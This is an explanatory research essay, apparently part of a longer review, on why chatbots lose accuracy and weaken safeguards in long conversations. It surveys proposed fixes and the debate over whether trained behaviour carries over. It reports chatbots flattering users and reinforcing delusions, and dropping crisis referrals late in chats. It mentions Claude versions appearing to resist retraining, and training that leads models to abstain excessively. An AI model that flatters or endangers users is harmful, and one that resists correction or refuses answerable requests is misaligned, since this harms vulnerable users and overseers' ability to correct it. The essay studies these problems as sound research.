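Long chats also contain more complaints and corrections. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M average two turns, while those in which the user comments on a reply average 5.5. Part of this gap exists because users can't comment before the first reply. Other chats may be long because users change the subject without opening a new chat. *Early ChatGPT User Portrait through the Lens of Data* (2023) suggests this explanation for the shared conversations it found with more than 700 messages.

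**Rewards.** Training can also reward the wrong thing in a perfectly familiar conversation. People normally give a preference only on the final message, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *MUSIC* (2025) adds that widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs, or of longer pairs that differ only in the last turn. If $r$ is the score for one reply and $R$ the value of the conversation's final result, then training of this kind raises the first of these quantities, while a user may care about the second:

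$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_t, a_t)\big] \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[R(x_T, a_T)\big].$$

Each early reply $a_t$ becomes part of the later input $x_T$, but the score $r$ doesn't account for this. If a request is incomplete and a guess would be right 30% of the time, a rater who sees only that turn may prefer the guess to a clarifying question, because the question doesn't answer the request yet. The question could still lead to a better result three turns later.

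This last problem isn't strictly a distribution shift, because it would remain even if the model were trained on exactly the same conversations it handles in use.

### Why a model can handle rare inputs

Taken literally, almost every conversation of any length is outside the training data, because hardly any two are the same word for word. A difference in frequency does harm only where the model also performs worse. To see why, sort conversations into groups by length. Let $p_b$ be group $b$'s share of training, $q_b$ its share of use, and $\ell_b$ the model's average loss on it. If training and use differ only in these shares, the extra loss in use is

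$$\sum_b (q_b - p_b)\,\ell_b.$$

When $\ell_b$ is the same for every group, the sum is zero, however rare long conversations were in training.

A small amount of long training data can be enough, as Llama 3 shows. When Meta fine-tuned it only on short examples, the model lost much of the skill with long texts that it had gained in pre-training. Mixing in about 0.1% long examples gave the best balance of performance on short and long texts. In the later preference stage, Meta used only short examples and saw no harm to long-text performance, as long as the fine-tuned model already handled long texts well. A small share of a big dataset can also be a large number of examples, such as the 3.7% of WildChat conversations, about 37,000, that have more than ten turns.

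These results cover question answering, summarising and reasoning over code, which all require the model to use the text in its context. It is less clear that 0.1% would be enough to keep a safeguard working after 200 turns of flattery, when the model's behaviour must not change in response to that text.

### The fall at the second turn

If two-turn chats are common in training, the rarity of long ones can't explain why Laban and colleagues saw accuracy fall when they split an instruction across two messages. Llama 3.1 8B is the most useful case because Meta published average conversation lengths for its model family's training data. The model was trained on many conversations with several turns, but it lost about as much accuracy as the average model in tests that split instructions across messages.

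A model's training dialogues may have contained a new request in each turn, rather than one request spread over several turns. A conversation that gives one request in pieces would then differ in type from the training data, which could hurt the model's performance at any length.

*TurnWise* removes this complication because the last message in each of its conversations is a request that makes sense on its own. A judge compares the model's reply in the conversation with its reply to the same request in a fresh chat. If the in-conversation reply wins 50% of the time, the earlier turns made no difference. For Olmo 3 7B, which was trained mostly on single-turn data, it won 38.9% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, it won only slightly more often, at 40.2%, despite that model's additional multi-turn training. Qwen 3 8B did slightly better in conversation, at 53.2%.

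The benchmark's other measure, which compares replies with a fixed set from GPT-4, gave a different result. Llama's win rate was 2.4 points higher in conversation than on single messages, while Olmo's was 5.4 points lower. This fits the idea that multi-turn data helps. But the two models differ in many other ways, and Llama's win rates were below 20% in both settings, so neither comparison is strong evidence.

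Rewarding replies one at a time is a more plausible cause of the early drop in accuracy. Meta's annotators compared replies separately at each turn, so Llama 3 could be trained on thousands of multi-turn conversations without being rewarded for waiting until it had all the details. A model trained this way should answer too early, as the models in the sharded tests did.

But the same habit could come from fine-tuning alone. Nearly every example in Tulu 3 is one message followed by one reply, and if most of those messages are complete requests, a model can learn to answer at once without any reward. In that case, the unfamiliar input would be an incomplete first message. Tack and colleagues say that developers still mostly train and test models on single, fully specified requests, a description that covers both possibilities.

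Adding more turns to the training data may do little if training still rewards the same behavior. In *AIR* (2025), including multi-turn contexts in preference data raised the second-turn score on a standard benchmark by only 0.7, although other kinds of retraining have had larger effects.

### Safeguards after hundreds of messages

It is much more plausible that such long conversations are rare in the training data. When Moore and colleagues restored 350 earlier messages before an excerpt, GPT-5.4 had to reply at around turn 185. If its training resembled the open datasets, it included many examples of refusing harmful requests in opening messages but almost none that late.

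General unfamiliarity alone doesn't easily explain how safeguards change in long conversations. It should weaken most safeguards together, but the added messages made GPT-5.4 more likely to support delusions without clearly changing its sycophancy. Lee's conversation also made some models riskier and others safer, so length alone can't determine the outcome.

Distribution shift is a real explanation only if we can use facts about models' training to predict which ones will fail before anyone tests them. OpenAI and Anthropic may have trained the safer models on long chats of this kind, which would explain why those models did better. But as long as the training data is secret, people can explain any result afterwards by assuming that the data included long chats if the model succeeded and lacked them if it failed.

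### How to tell the explanations apart

Other explanations make different predictions, and researchers could check most of them cheaply.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What unfamiliar length predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Models use long texts poorly | The same history does as much harm pasted into one message as spread over many turns | If the number of turns is what's unfamiliar, the pasted version does less harm |
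| The model lacks information | The loss disappears once the user has supplied every detail | The loss remains |
| Different people have long chats | Chats that later become long already have worse replies in the first turn | First replies are equally good |
| Training rewards single replies | A new reward helps, even with the same training conversations | Longer training conversations help, even with the same reward |

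**Limits on using long text** are an unlikely cause of the accuracy loss. *TurnWise* limits conversations to eight turns and about 4,700 tokens to avoid this problem, and many models still did worse in conversation. For chats of several hundred messages, these limits remain a possible explanation. The pasting test would help, but a pasted transcript also hides which earlier replies the model wrote, so a difference could come from that instead of from the number of turns. Researchers could add a third version that keeps the real turns but attributes the chatbot's replies to another speaker.

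**Missing information** explains why an early reply is wrong, since the user hasn't yet said everything. It can't explain a wrong final answer in the sharded tests, because by then the model has every detail, and models did almost as well as usual when they received the same details in one list. With safeguards, a longer history can help because it contains more warning signs. That would explain why some models became safer, without assuming anything about their training.

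Differences between users can badly skew raw chat logs. People who get pushback from a chatbot may leave, so the conversations that last will contain more of the replies that kept them there. This selection effect can't explain why GPT-5.4 did worse with more history on a fixed set of excerpts, since the user's latest messages stayed the same. But it could easily be part of why long real conversations look so much worse than short ones. Checking for this in the first replies would require only complete logs, not a new experiment.

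**The reward** is harder to test because developers usually change the training conversations and the scoring together. To separate their effects, researchers would need to train four versions of one model, one for each combination of conversation length (short or long) and scoring method (single replies or the final result).

To test whether unfamiliar length itself causes the failures, researchers could train copies of an open model on conversations capped at, say, 5, 20 and 80 turns, with the same subjects and the same total amount of text. If unfamiliar length is the cause, each copy should begin to fail some way past its own cap. If all three begin to fail at the same turn, their training lengths are not the reason.

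## Do training and product changes close the gap?

Researchers have closed most of the accuracy gap in some small open models by retraining them, at least when a cooperative user reveals one task in pieces. Commercial models from 2026 still lose accuracy in similar tests. OpenAI reports large improvements in ChatGPT's safeguards, but its published tests leave out some of the behaviours that changed most in GPT-5.4 as conversations got longer.

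### Repeating, rewriting and starting again

The simplest fix is to repeat what the user has already said. On the four tasks with right-or-wrong answers, repeating every earlier detail in each message raised GPT-4o's average only from 59.1 to 65.3. Laban and colleagues also tried a final recap. They ran the conversation as usual, then told the model in a last message that its answers were wrong, listed every detail and asked it to try again. This raised the average to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 that GPT-4o scored with complete instructions. The recap would be hard to use in a real application, because there is no way to know which detail will be the user's last.

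The recap also gives an idea of how much the earlier conversation hurts performance. The final message contains everything the model needs. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it received such a list in a fresh chat, but it scored 14 points lower with the failed conversation still in its context, even though it had already had several attempts.

Warning the model helps much less. Laban and colleagues added a sentence to GPT-4o's system prompt saying that the user might not give all the information at once and that the model could ask for clarification. Its average score rose only from 59.1 to 60.2. Its programming score rose from 61.3 to 68.0, but its score on tool calls fell from 65.0 to 59.0.

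Lowering the model's temperature made GPT-4o only somewhat more reliable in sharded conversations and didn't help GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's unreliability went from 49.8 to 51.0 with the simulated user's temperature left at 1, since a developer can't make users more predictable.

A more drastic fix is to start again in a clean context. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, automated this by watching for signs of uncertainty. For a reply of $n$ tokens, they calculate the average entropy

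$$\bar{H} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{v} P_i(v)\log P_i(v),$$

where $P_i(v)$ is the probability that the model gave to token $v$ at position $i$. The value is high when many different tokens seemed plausible. If it jumps by more than a set threshold from one turn to the next, the system has the model rewrite all the user's messages as a single request. A fresh copy of the model answers that request, and the conversation continues from there.

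It is less clear that a jump in uncertainty is the best moment to reset. With Llama 3.1 8B, Khalid and colleagues compared resetting at these jumps with resetting at random moments and after every five details. On tool calls, resetting at jumps gained 12.5 points with fewer resets, against 4.5 for random resets and 8.5 for regular ones. On database queries, it gained 40.0 points against 26.1 for regular resets, but it also reset 96 times instead of 44, which could explain the difference. Each comparison used only 50 questions, so chance could account for a gap of a few points.

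In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put a second model between the user and the assistant. This "mediator" rewrites the conversation as one complete request, which the assistant then answers. The mediator needs no training. Another model compares a few failed conversations with complete instructions that worked, and turns the differences into written rules for the mediator. One rule is to collect details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies.

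The table compares these fixes for GPT-4o-mini on the same four tasks. The last column gives each gain as a fraction of the gap between the sharded score and the score with complete instructions.

| Fix | Tested by | Sharded score | Score with the fix | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising the conversation | Liu and colleagues | 53.6 | 54.7 | 3% |
| Storing and retrieving facts about the user | Liu and colleagues | 53.6 | 56.5 | 9% |
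| Repeating all details in every message | Laban and colleagues | 50.4 | 61.8 | 31% |
| Final recap | Laban and colleagues | 50.4 | 66.5 | 44% |
| Rewriting as one request | Liu and colleagues | 53.6 | 73.9 | 61% |
| Resetting after a jump in uncertainty | Khalid and colleagues | 50.4 | 84.3 | 93% |

The 93% figure is probably too high. Khalid and colleagues took the sharded scores from the original paper instead of rerunning those conversations, and ran each question three times instead of ten. A fair ranking would require testing all six fixes in the same simulation.

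Summaries and memory helped very little, presumably because the model already had every fact in its context. A summary can also preserve the model's wrong guesses, which the mediator's rules exclude. Excluding those guesses can't explain all of the mediator's benefit, because Li and colleagues recovered only about 15% of the loss when they replaced earlier replies with "Acknowledged". Gathering the user's details into one request seems to help as well, although the two experiments used different models.

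The mediator also helped stronger models, raising scores from 48.5 to 72.6 for GPT-5.2 and from 60.8 to 81.9 for the reasoning version of DeepSeek V3.2. Both still fell well short of the scores above 90 that they reached with complete instructions.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues go further and argue that training alone cannot close the gap. If $C$ is the conversation, $I$ is what the user wants and $R$ is the reply, they write

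$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C).$$

A model can be excellent at carrying out requests and still fail because it misjudges what the user wants. One argument is that people leave out so much that no amount of training could enable a model to recover their intent from the conversation. This is a good argument about the early turns, but it doesn't apply to the last turn of a sharded test, when the conversation contains every detail. Retraining experiments have since shown that models can learn to use those details much better.

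### Rewarding a model for waiting

Models in the sharded tests often answer before they have the facts. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, used reinforcement learning to make waiting pay. They trained small Qwen models on maths and programming problems in four steps:

1. The model solves complete problems in one message. Its average reward, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, becomes the baseline.
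2. The problems then arrive in two pieces. In 90% of conversations, the simulated user reveals everything and the model earns 1 for a correct final answer. In the other 10%, the user stops early and the model earns 1 only if it abstains, which means saying that it can't answer yet.
3. Whenever the average reward reaches 80% of the baseline, the problems arrive in one more piece, up to a maximum of five.
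4. Finally, the number of pieces varies at random.

The gradual increase matters because a model that starts training on long conversations rarely succeeds, so it gets little reward to learn from. Qwen3-1.7B kept 63.2% of its accuracy in sharded conversations when training began at step 4, and 71.9% when it included all four steps.

Averaged over four tasks, Qwen3-8B's accuracy with sharded prompts was 62.6% of its accuracy when one message listed the same details. Training raised that share to 75.1%. The model's score on sharded maths problems rose from 72.8 to 82.2. Its score on database queries rose from 46.1 to 63.2 even though the training included none, but its score on tool calls only rose from 48.5 to 52.3. Teaching the same model to imitate replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead left the share of accuracy it kept almost unchanged at 62.7%, which isn't surprising, since Gemini 2.5 Pro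 also loses accuracy in conversation.

The proportion of incomplete conversations turned out to be critical. These are the results for Qwen3-1.7B:

| Incomplete conversations in training | Accuracy kept in sharded conversations | Abstains when details are missing |
|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
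| 40% | 47.1% | 80.3% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Some arithmetic explains the collapse. Let $m$ be the share of incomplete conversations and $p$ the model's chance of solving a complete one. A model that can't tell the two apart earns $m$ on average by always abstaining and $(1-m)p$ by always answering. Abstaining therefore pays better when

$$m > \frac{p}{1+p}.$$

If the model solves 40% of the complete problems, the tipping point is about 29%. That figure is approximate because real models can partly detect when something is missing, but accuracy did start to fall steeply near it.

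The results in the table also fit the idea that ordinary rewards encourage models to answer too early. Multi-turn training with a reward only for correct answers raised the share of accuracy kept by 5.5 points, and adding a reward for abstaining raised it by another 7.6 points. However, the second change also introduced a new kind of training conversation, which could account for some of the additional gain.

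The scheme can fail to reward sensible answers. In the snowball problem, if the user stops before mentioning that snowballs melt, the remaining facts give an answer of three hours. The model would earn nothing for that answer because the scheme counts the conversation as incomplete. Training on such cases could make a model hesitate to answer problems that are complete.

### Teaching a model from its own best answers

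A model that fails in conversation can usually solve the same problem when it gets all the details at once. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026), in *Found in Conversation*, used that ability as the teacher. They first fine-tuned each model to ask for missing details or wait for them. A frozen copy of the original model then read all the details in one message, while the copy in training went through the conversation turn by turn. For every token of the final answer, they compared the probabilities that the two copies gave to each possible next token, $p^{T}$ for the teacher and $p^{S}$ for the student. Training reduced the average of

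$$D_{JS}(p^{T}, p^{S}) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(p^{T} \,\|\, q) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(p^{S} \,\|\, q), \qquad q = \tfrac{1}{2}(p^{T} + p^{S}).$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and the whole expression is 0 when teacher and student agree exactly. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas the reinforcement learning described above gives it only one number per conversation.

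On maths, the results were strong:

| Model | One message, before | One message, after | Turn by turn, before | Turn by turn, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60.2 | 52.6 | 39.2 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 71.5 | 72.3 | 44.7 | 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.0 | 82.6 | 58.9 | 78.7 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 82.2 | 77.8 | 54.4 | 77.1 |
| Phi-4 14B | 89.4 | 88.0 | 61.2 | 82.4 |

The training recovered between 75% and 100% of the lost accuracy, but it lowered the smallest model's score on single messages by 7.6 points. Learning to wait was only part of the benefit, since fine-tuning alone raised Llama 3.1 8B from 44.7 to 55.6 and the self-teaching stage produced the rest of the gain. Four fixes based on prompts or extra checks, such as a rule telling the model to wait, helped these models little and sometimes made them worse.

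The retrained models also improved on database queries and tool calls, with at most 201 extra examples per task. Some of the gain on tool calls came from better formatting. Before retraining, Phi-4 often broke the strict format that the test requires, and it scored 67.3 on single messages. After retraining, it scored 89.0 turn by turn.

Two other methods from May 2026 use the same principle. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, a frozen copy of the model reads the original instruction and scores the answer that the model being trained gives at the end of a conversation. *MAIGO* also trains the replies in the middle of the conversation, and adds a separate term to the training objective to preserve the model's behaviour on complete instructions.

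Luo and colleagues took a different route and trained models to do without the full conversation. At turn $t$, the model reads the question $q$, its notes so far $m_t$ and the new detail $s_t$, and rewrites its notes in at most 256 tokens. It answers at the end from the question and the final notes. Only the final answer earns a reward, so the method has to work out which notes were useful. It does this by running each problem four times and giving every turn in run $g$ the same credit,

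$$A^{(g)} = R^{(g)} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{h=1}^{4} R^{(h)},$$

where $R^{(g)}$ is 1 if the run ended in a correct answer and 0 if it didn't. If one run in four succeeds, every set of notes in that run gets a credit of 0.75, and the notes in the failed runs get −0.25.

Using such notes, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters improved from 37.0% to 87.7% on primary-school maths and from 26.0% to 63.8% on harder problems that it hadn't trained on. But inserting four irrelevant passages between turns cut its score on the harder problems to 43.8%, and a smaller model lost its entire advantage over the untrained version after two. Including irrelevant text in the training raised the larger model's score to 57.0% in the test with the most irrelevant text, an encouraging result because real conversations often digress.

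### Users who consider a change

All of this training assumed a user who adds details and rarely changes anything. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a common complication, in which the user considers a change and then drops it. For example, a user who wants four bags of something asks whether two would be enough, then decides to stay with four. The task is the same, but the conversation now contains a number that the model must ignore.

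Eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, averaged 91.7% when given complete instructions and 55.4% when the details arrived over several turns. The multi-turn average fell to 47.4% when the user also proposed a change and then rejected it, and to 51.0% when the user asked two harmless questions about an existing detail. In about 60% of the new errors after a rejected change, the final reply contained the rejected content, so the models seem to have treated the suggestion as an instruction.

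The 36-point drop between complete and gradual instructions may be overstated, because five of the eight models scored 42% or 43% on database queries in conversation. Such different models are unlikely to get lost to the same degree. Chen, Chen and colleagues score only the final reply, so a shared habit, such as replying with only the part that changed, may have lowered the scores. On programming, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Luna fell only from 96% to 93%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash from 98% to 95%. The researchers suggest that recent work on coding assistants may have helped. If so, developers can already close most of the gap where they train for it.

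Chen, Chen and colleagues also adapted the self-teaching method to users who change their minds, by giving the teacher the user's final version of the task. Across four open models and all types of conversation, average accuracy rose from 40.3% to 51.1%, compared with 47.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy improved most on tool calls and least on programming. But on maths problems with a rejected change, Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 37.9% to 23.3%.

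For Llama 3.1 8B on maths, this training recovered about half of the accuracy lost when details arrived gradually. Chen, Wu and Leskovec had recovered all of it for the same model, but their training includes a stage that teaches the model to wait, and they score the model's best attempt instead of its last. Either difference could explain the better result. The largest model that either group retrained has 26 billion parameters, and it's unknown whether leading developers use these methods.

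### OpenAI's tests of its safeguards

Two months after it acknowledged that safeguards could weaken in long chats, OpenAI published its first figure on the problem. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the company's latest models "maintained over 95% reliability in longer conversations". The test used long conversations in which the user asks for instructions for self-harm or suicide. OpenAI built them from real-world scenarios, chosen because a model was likely to fail them.

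OpenAI doesn't say how long the conversations are or exactly what counts as reliable. It also scored the new GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, again without stating their length. In that test, 91% of replies met OpenAI's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. This doesn't mean the model is safer in long chats, because the two sets of conversations differ. Refusing to give instructions is also a narrower task than replying well to someone in distress.

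OpenAI changed the product as well as the model, and ChatGPT now moves sensitive conversations to safer models. A model that takes over partway through a chat would normally receive everything the previous model wrote, as in a replay test.

In May 2026, OpenAI described another measure called safety summaries. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, and ChatGPT can use these notes in later conversations. For example, an ambiguous question may look harmless unless ChatGPT knows that the person showed signs of wanting to hurt someone in an earlier chat. OpenAI also trained ChatGPT to connect warning signs within a single conversation.

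The company reports these improvements in how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe reply:

| Test | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations, with GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

OpenAI gives no rates before or after the change, but the 50% figure puts a limit on the earlier rate. Let $a$ be the share of safe replies before the update. If the improvement is relative, the new share is $1.5a$, which can't exceed 1, so

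$$a \leq \frac{1}{1.5} \approx 67\%.$$

If OpenAI means percentage points, $a$ was at most 50%. On either reading, at least a third of the replies in its long self-harm test fell short before the update. The test used deliberately hard cases, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be far lower. Still, the October figure of over 95% didn't cover every kind of long conversation about self-harm. A model that reliably refuses open requests for instructions can still misunderstand an ambiguous one.

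The same distinction helps to reconcile OpenAI's figures with DelusionEval's. In DelusionEval, GPT-5.4 almost never helped with self-harm, which agrees with OpenAI's October figure. It also discouraged self-harm less often after a longer history, but the October test didn't cover discouragement. OpenAI has also published figures for delusions and emotional reliance, but none that show how they change as a conversation gets longer.

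GPT-5.4 came out before the May update, so newer versions of ChatGPT may do better at discouraging self-harm in long chats. But the safety summaries cover only self-harm and harm to others, so there is less reason to expect improvement on delusions. Rerunning DelusionEval on a current model, both in ChatGPT and through the developer interface, would show whether ChatGPT has improved in either area.

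### Safety training over several turns

OpenAI hasn't published its training method in enough detail for others to repeat it. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, give a full account of theirs, which trains small models that handle images and text. A second model plays the attacker and adapts each message to the last reply. It also scores every reply for safety, usefulness and accuracy, which gives a combined score $r_t$ between 0 and 1 for turn $t$. The reward for a conversation of $T$ turns is

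$$R = \lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t.$$

Suppose nine replies score 1 and one scores 0. The average is 0.9, which looks good even though the reply that scored 0 may have been dangerous. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the reward drops to 0.45.

The safety score of the larger, 7-billion-parameter model rose from 24.7 to 64.9 out of 100 in conversations and from 56.2 to 87.9 on single messages. Its helpfulness also improved in both settings, so it didn't become safer simply by refusing everything. But it remained much less safe in conversations than on single messages, and the researchers note that the failures moved to later turns. No conversation had more than ten turns, so the model might still fail at turn 15, and its safety over hundreds of turns wasn't tested.

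### What stronger safeguards cost

Because emergencies are rare, even an accurate detector raises mostly false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. Suppose a detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of all other messages. The share of its alarms that are real is then

$$\frac{0.0005 \times 0.95}{0.0005 \times 0.95 + 0.9995 \times 0.01} \approx 4.5\%.$$

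About 21 in 22 alarms would be false. That may be acceptable if an alarm only adds a sentence about a helpline, but much less so if it blocks a reply or ends the conversation. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases.

In OpenAI's tests, users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without safety summaries. But a small group, such as novelists whose characters are suicidal, could get worse replies without this showing up in an average over everyday chats. OpenAI rated the summaries 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so they contain some errors, and an error could make ChatGPT needlessly wary in later conversations.

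Models that wait for more information have a similar problem. In the sharded tests, the user always has another detail to give, so a question rarely wastes a turn. Real users may have already said everything they know, or may want a rough answer immediately. Liu, Zhu and colleagues give this as a reason not to train models to keep asking. However, the models that Chen, Wu and Leskovec retrained used up to a third fewer tokens per conversation, because they asked short questions instead of giving long wrong answers. Neither group measured how much the questions would annoy people. OpenAI likewise gives no figures on how often users follow its break reminders.

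Fixes for accuracy can also work against fixes for safety. Resetting a chat, rewriting it as one request or reducing it to 256 tokens of notes all help a model by discarding most of the conversation. If a user who wants help with a spreadsheet mentions not having slept for two nights, the rewritten request can leave that out without affecting the spreadsheet work, but a safeguard may depend on it. An application that resets its context would therefore need to store warning signs separately, much as safety summaries do.

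Storing these notes reduces users' privacy. Someone who opens a new chat may expect nothing from the old one to carry over, and a note about suicidal thoughts is highly sensitive. OpenAI says that it writes the notes only for serious safety concerns, keeps them for a limited time and doesn't use them for general personalisation. It doesn't say how long it keeps them, or whether users can read, correct or delete them.

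## What do these failures show about how far trained behaviour carries over?

Developers train a model on a limited set of examples and rely on its behaviour to carry over to new conversations, but in some long chats it doesn't. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, see this as an early sign of a much larger danger. Their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that AI far more capable than people, if built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone. They discuss chatbots mainly in the book's online supplement.

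Yudkowsky and Soares expect trained AI systems to depart from what their training rewarded once conditions change, and their argument relies on a comparison with evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, which spread desires, such as those for sex and rich food, that led to children in the environment of the time. People still have those desires, but many now use birth control, and few seek out the sperm and egg banks that could give them hundreds of children.

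*Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was…*, a page of the supplement, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks from its owner. Any of these preferences would have produced a red barn in training, so the training record isn't enough to tell which one the AI has.

### The inference from delusional chats

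Yudkowsky and Soares apply this to chatbots in *AI-Induced Psychosis*, which dates from August 2025. Their inference has five steps:

1. Chatbots readily state that encouraging psychotic beliefs is wrong, and can describe how to avoid it.
2. They encourage such beliefs anyway in some conversations, so ignorance of the rule can't be the cause.
3. Developers didn't want this behaviour, and months of effort failed to stop it.
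4. Training therefore doesn't reliably produce the aims that developers intend. It produces "brittle proxies", which match those aims in ordinary conditions and come apart from them elsewhere.
5. A much more capable system would pursue its proxies with far more power, in conditions unlike its training, and the result would be catastrophic.

The third step rests on OpenAI's difficulty in reducing flattery. On 25 April 2025 the company released a version of GPT-4o that flattered users heavily. By 28 April it had replaced an instruction in ChatGPT's system prompt to match the user's "vibe" with one to avoid sycophancy. Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT came after that change. But Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that AI companies had announced little about delusions specifically, so this is evidence about attempts to reduce flattery in general. Those attempts also partly worked. A note on the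 page quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 gave sycophantic replies in under 6% of targeted tests, down from 14.5%.

The inference concerns what the chatbot wrote, which a transcript shows regardless of what caused the user's illness. Some of these users may have become psychotic anyway, since about 3% of people have a psychotic episode at some point in their lives, but that does not undermine the inference. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an imaginary man called John, who agrees that flattering people on the edge of psychosis is harmful and then does it to his friends. John behaves badly however fragile his friends already were.

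### Did the models learn what training rewarded?

A simpler explanation, which the fourth step omits, is that the models learned exactly what training rewarded and the reward was wrong. Yudkowsky suggested something similar in June 2025, when he asked The New York Times what a person slowly going insane looks like to a corporation and answered "an additional monthly user" (quoted in Longreads, 2025). If people prefer flattering replies and developers train models on those preferences, flattery is the expected result. OpenAI said that reducing sycophancy can also reduce user satisfaction, which fits this explanation.

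If so, OpenAI's training produced the behaviour it rewarded, which was not the behaviour OpenAI wanted. That problem is easier to fix than the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because a company can change what it rewards. The fall from 14.5% to under 6% came after OpenAI added examples that would normally draw excessive agreement and trained the model not to agree.

The loss of crisis referrals late in a chat supports their view better, since it's hard to see why anyone would have rewarded it. Even so, training may never have scored replies that late in a conversation.

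### Critics of the comparison with evolution

*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) is about AI training in general and was written two years before the delusion cases became news. Pope's main objection is that evolution trains people only indirectly, by adjusting the genome once a generation, while a brain makes, by Pope's rough estimate, 1.2 billion learning updates in 20 years. Because modern people do that learning in the modern environment, they and ancestral humans are the products of different "training runs", and the differences between them don't show what happens when one trained system meets new conditions.

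Pope's distinction is a good reason to drop evolution as evidence, but it makes the chatbot failures more relevant. A chat model has already finished training when it meets a conversation unlike its training text. Pope says the human case has no equivalent, so the chatbot failures are direct evidence of what happens in that situation.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) discuss chatbots in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI. They point out that natural selection can change behaviour only through the genome, which contains none of what a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains language models, adjusts every parameter directly. They think this makes a model's behaviour much easier to predict from its training, just as a child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very likely condemn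 it too.

Developers have fine control over a model's parameters, but gradient descent adjusts those parameters only in response to training examples. If the examples include almost no chats of 200 turns, that control doesn't extend to how the model behaves at turn 200.

Barnett and colleagues also reply to a list of AI misbehaviour in the supplement, which includes chatbots that drove users to delusion and suicide. They call all of it rare, and human rather than alien. If the misbehaviour is human, that counts against the claim that these systems have alien drives. It does little to show that training carries over, because a chatbot that flatters a deluded user is failing in a human way but still doing what OpenAI trained its models not to do.

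The rarity of these failures also matters little here, because Yudkowsky and Soares already accept that chatbots treat most users well. With so many users, even rare problems affect many people. Nicholls and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be about 630,000 people out of 900 million. However, the estimate doesn't measure how often ChatGPT made these users worse.

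### Models that resist the same history

Two of the five models that replied to Lee became safer with the same history that made GPT-4o riskier. Nicholls and colleagues conclude that delusional reinforcement is a "preventable alignment failure" and that developers should now have to match the safer models. The result at least shows that training a language model doesn't inevitably produce this failure.

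In *Doesn't the Claude chatbot show signs of being aligned?*, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a 2024 experiment in which versions of Claude appeared to resist retraining that would have made them more harmful. They argue that many brittle proxies for harmlessness would lead to the same resistance, so it isn't strong evidence that the models care about harmlessness itself. By the same reasoning, one transcript can't rule out that Claude's good replies to Lee came from a narrow habit of recognising conversations like Lee's, which could fail on a different kind of delusion.

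There is a limit to how far this reply can go, though. Let $H$ be the claim that training leaves models with the wrong aims, and let $E$ be a failure in some test. Probability theory requires that

$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E).$$

Our current confidence in $H$ is thus a weighted average of what it should be after a failure and after a success, so if a failure raises it, a success must lower it. Suppose our confidence starts at 50%, and a failure is 90% likely if $H$ is true and 60% likely if it is false. A failure then raises our confidence to 60%, and a success lowers it to 20%. A success would leave our confidence unchanged only if a failure were equally likely either way, and then GPT-4o's failures wouldn't support $H$ either.

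Barnett and colleagues object more broadly that the theory is unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares did predict in August 2025 that companies would probably get delusional replies mostly under control. But they also said that such a fix would leave the underlying cause in place, so its success would be consistent with both their view and their critics'.

### Will anyone see the next failure in time?

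Developers can read a failed conversation, collect others like it and train the model again, which natural selection can't do. Barnett and colleagues credit this routine with making OpenAI's models far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5. They expect it to keep working because AI systems will pass through many intermediate levels of power, at which people can still notice and correct problems. Yudkowsky and Soares think the routine stops working once a system is powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to learn from such a failure.

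Improvements after retraining support Barnett and colleagues' view of chatbots, but the fixes came late. OpenAI acknowledged the weakness in long chats in August 2025, four months after Adam Raine's death, and announced its safety summaries in May 2026. Developers can narrow a gap once they have seen it, but there is much less reason to think they will see the next one before it hurts someone.

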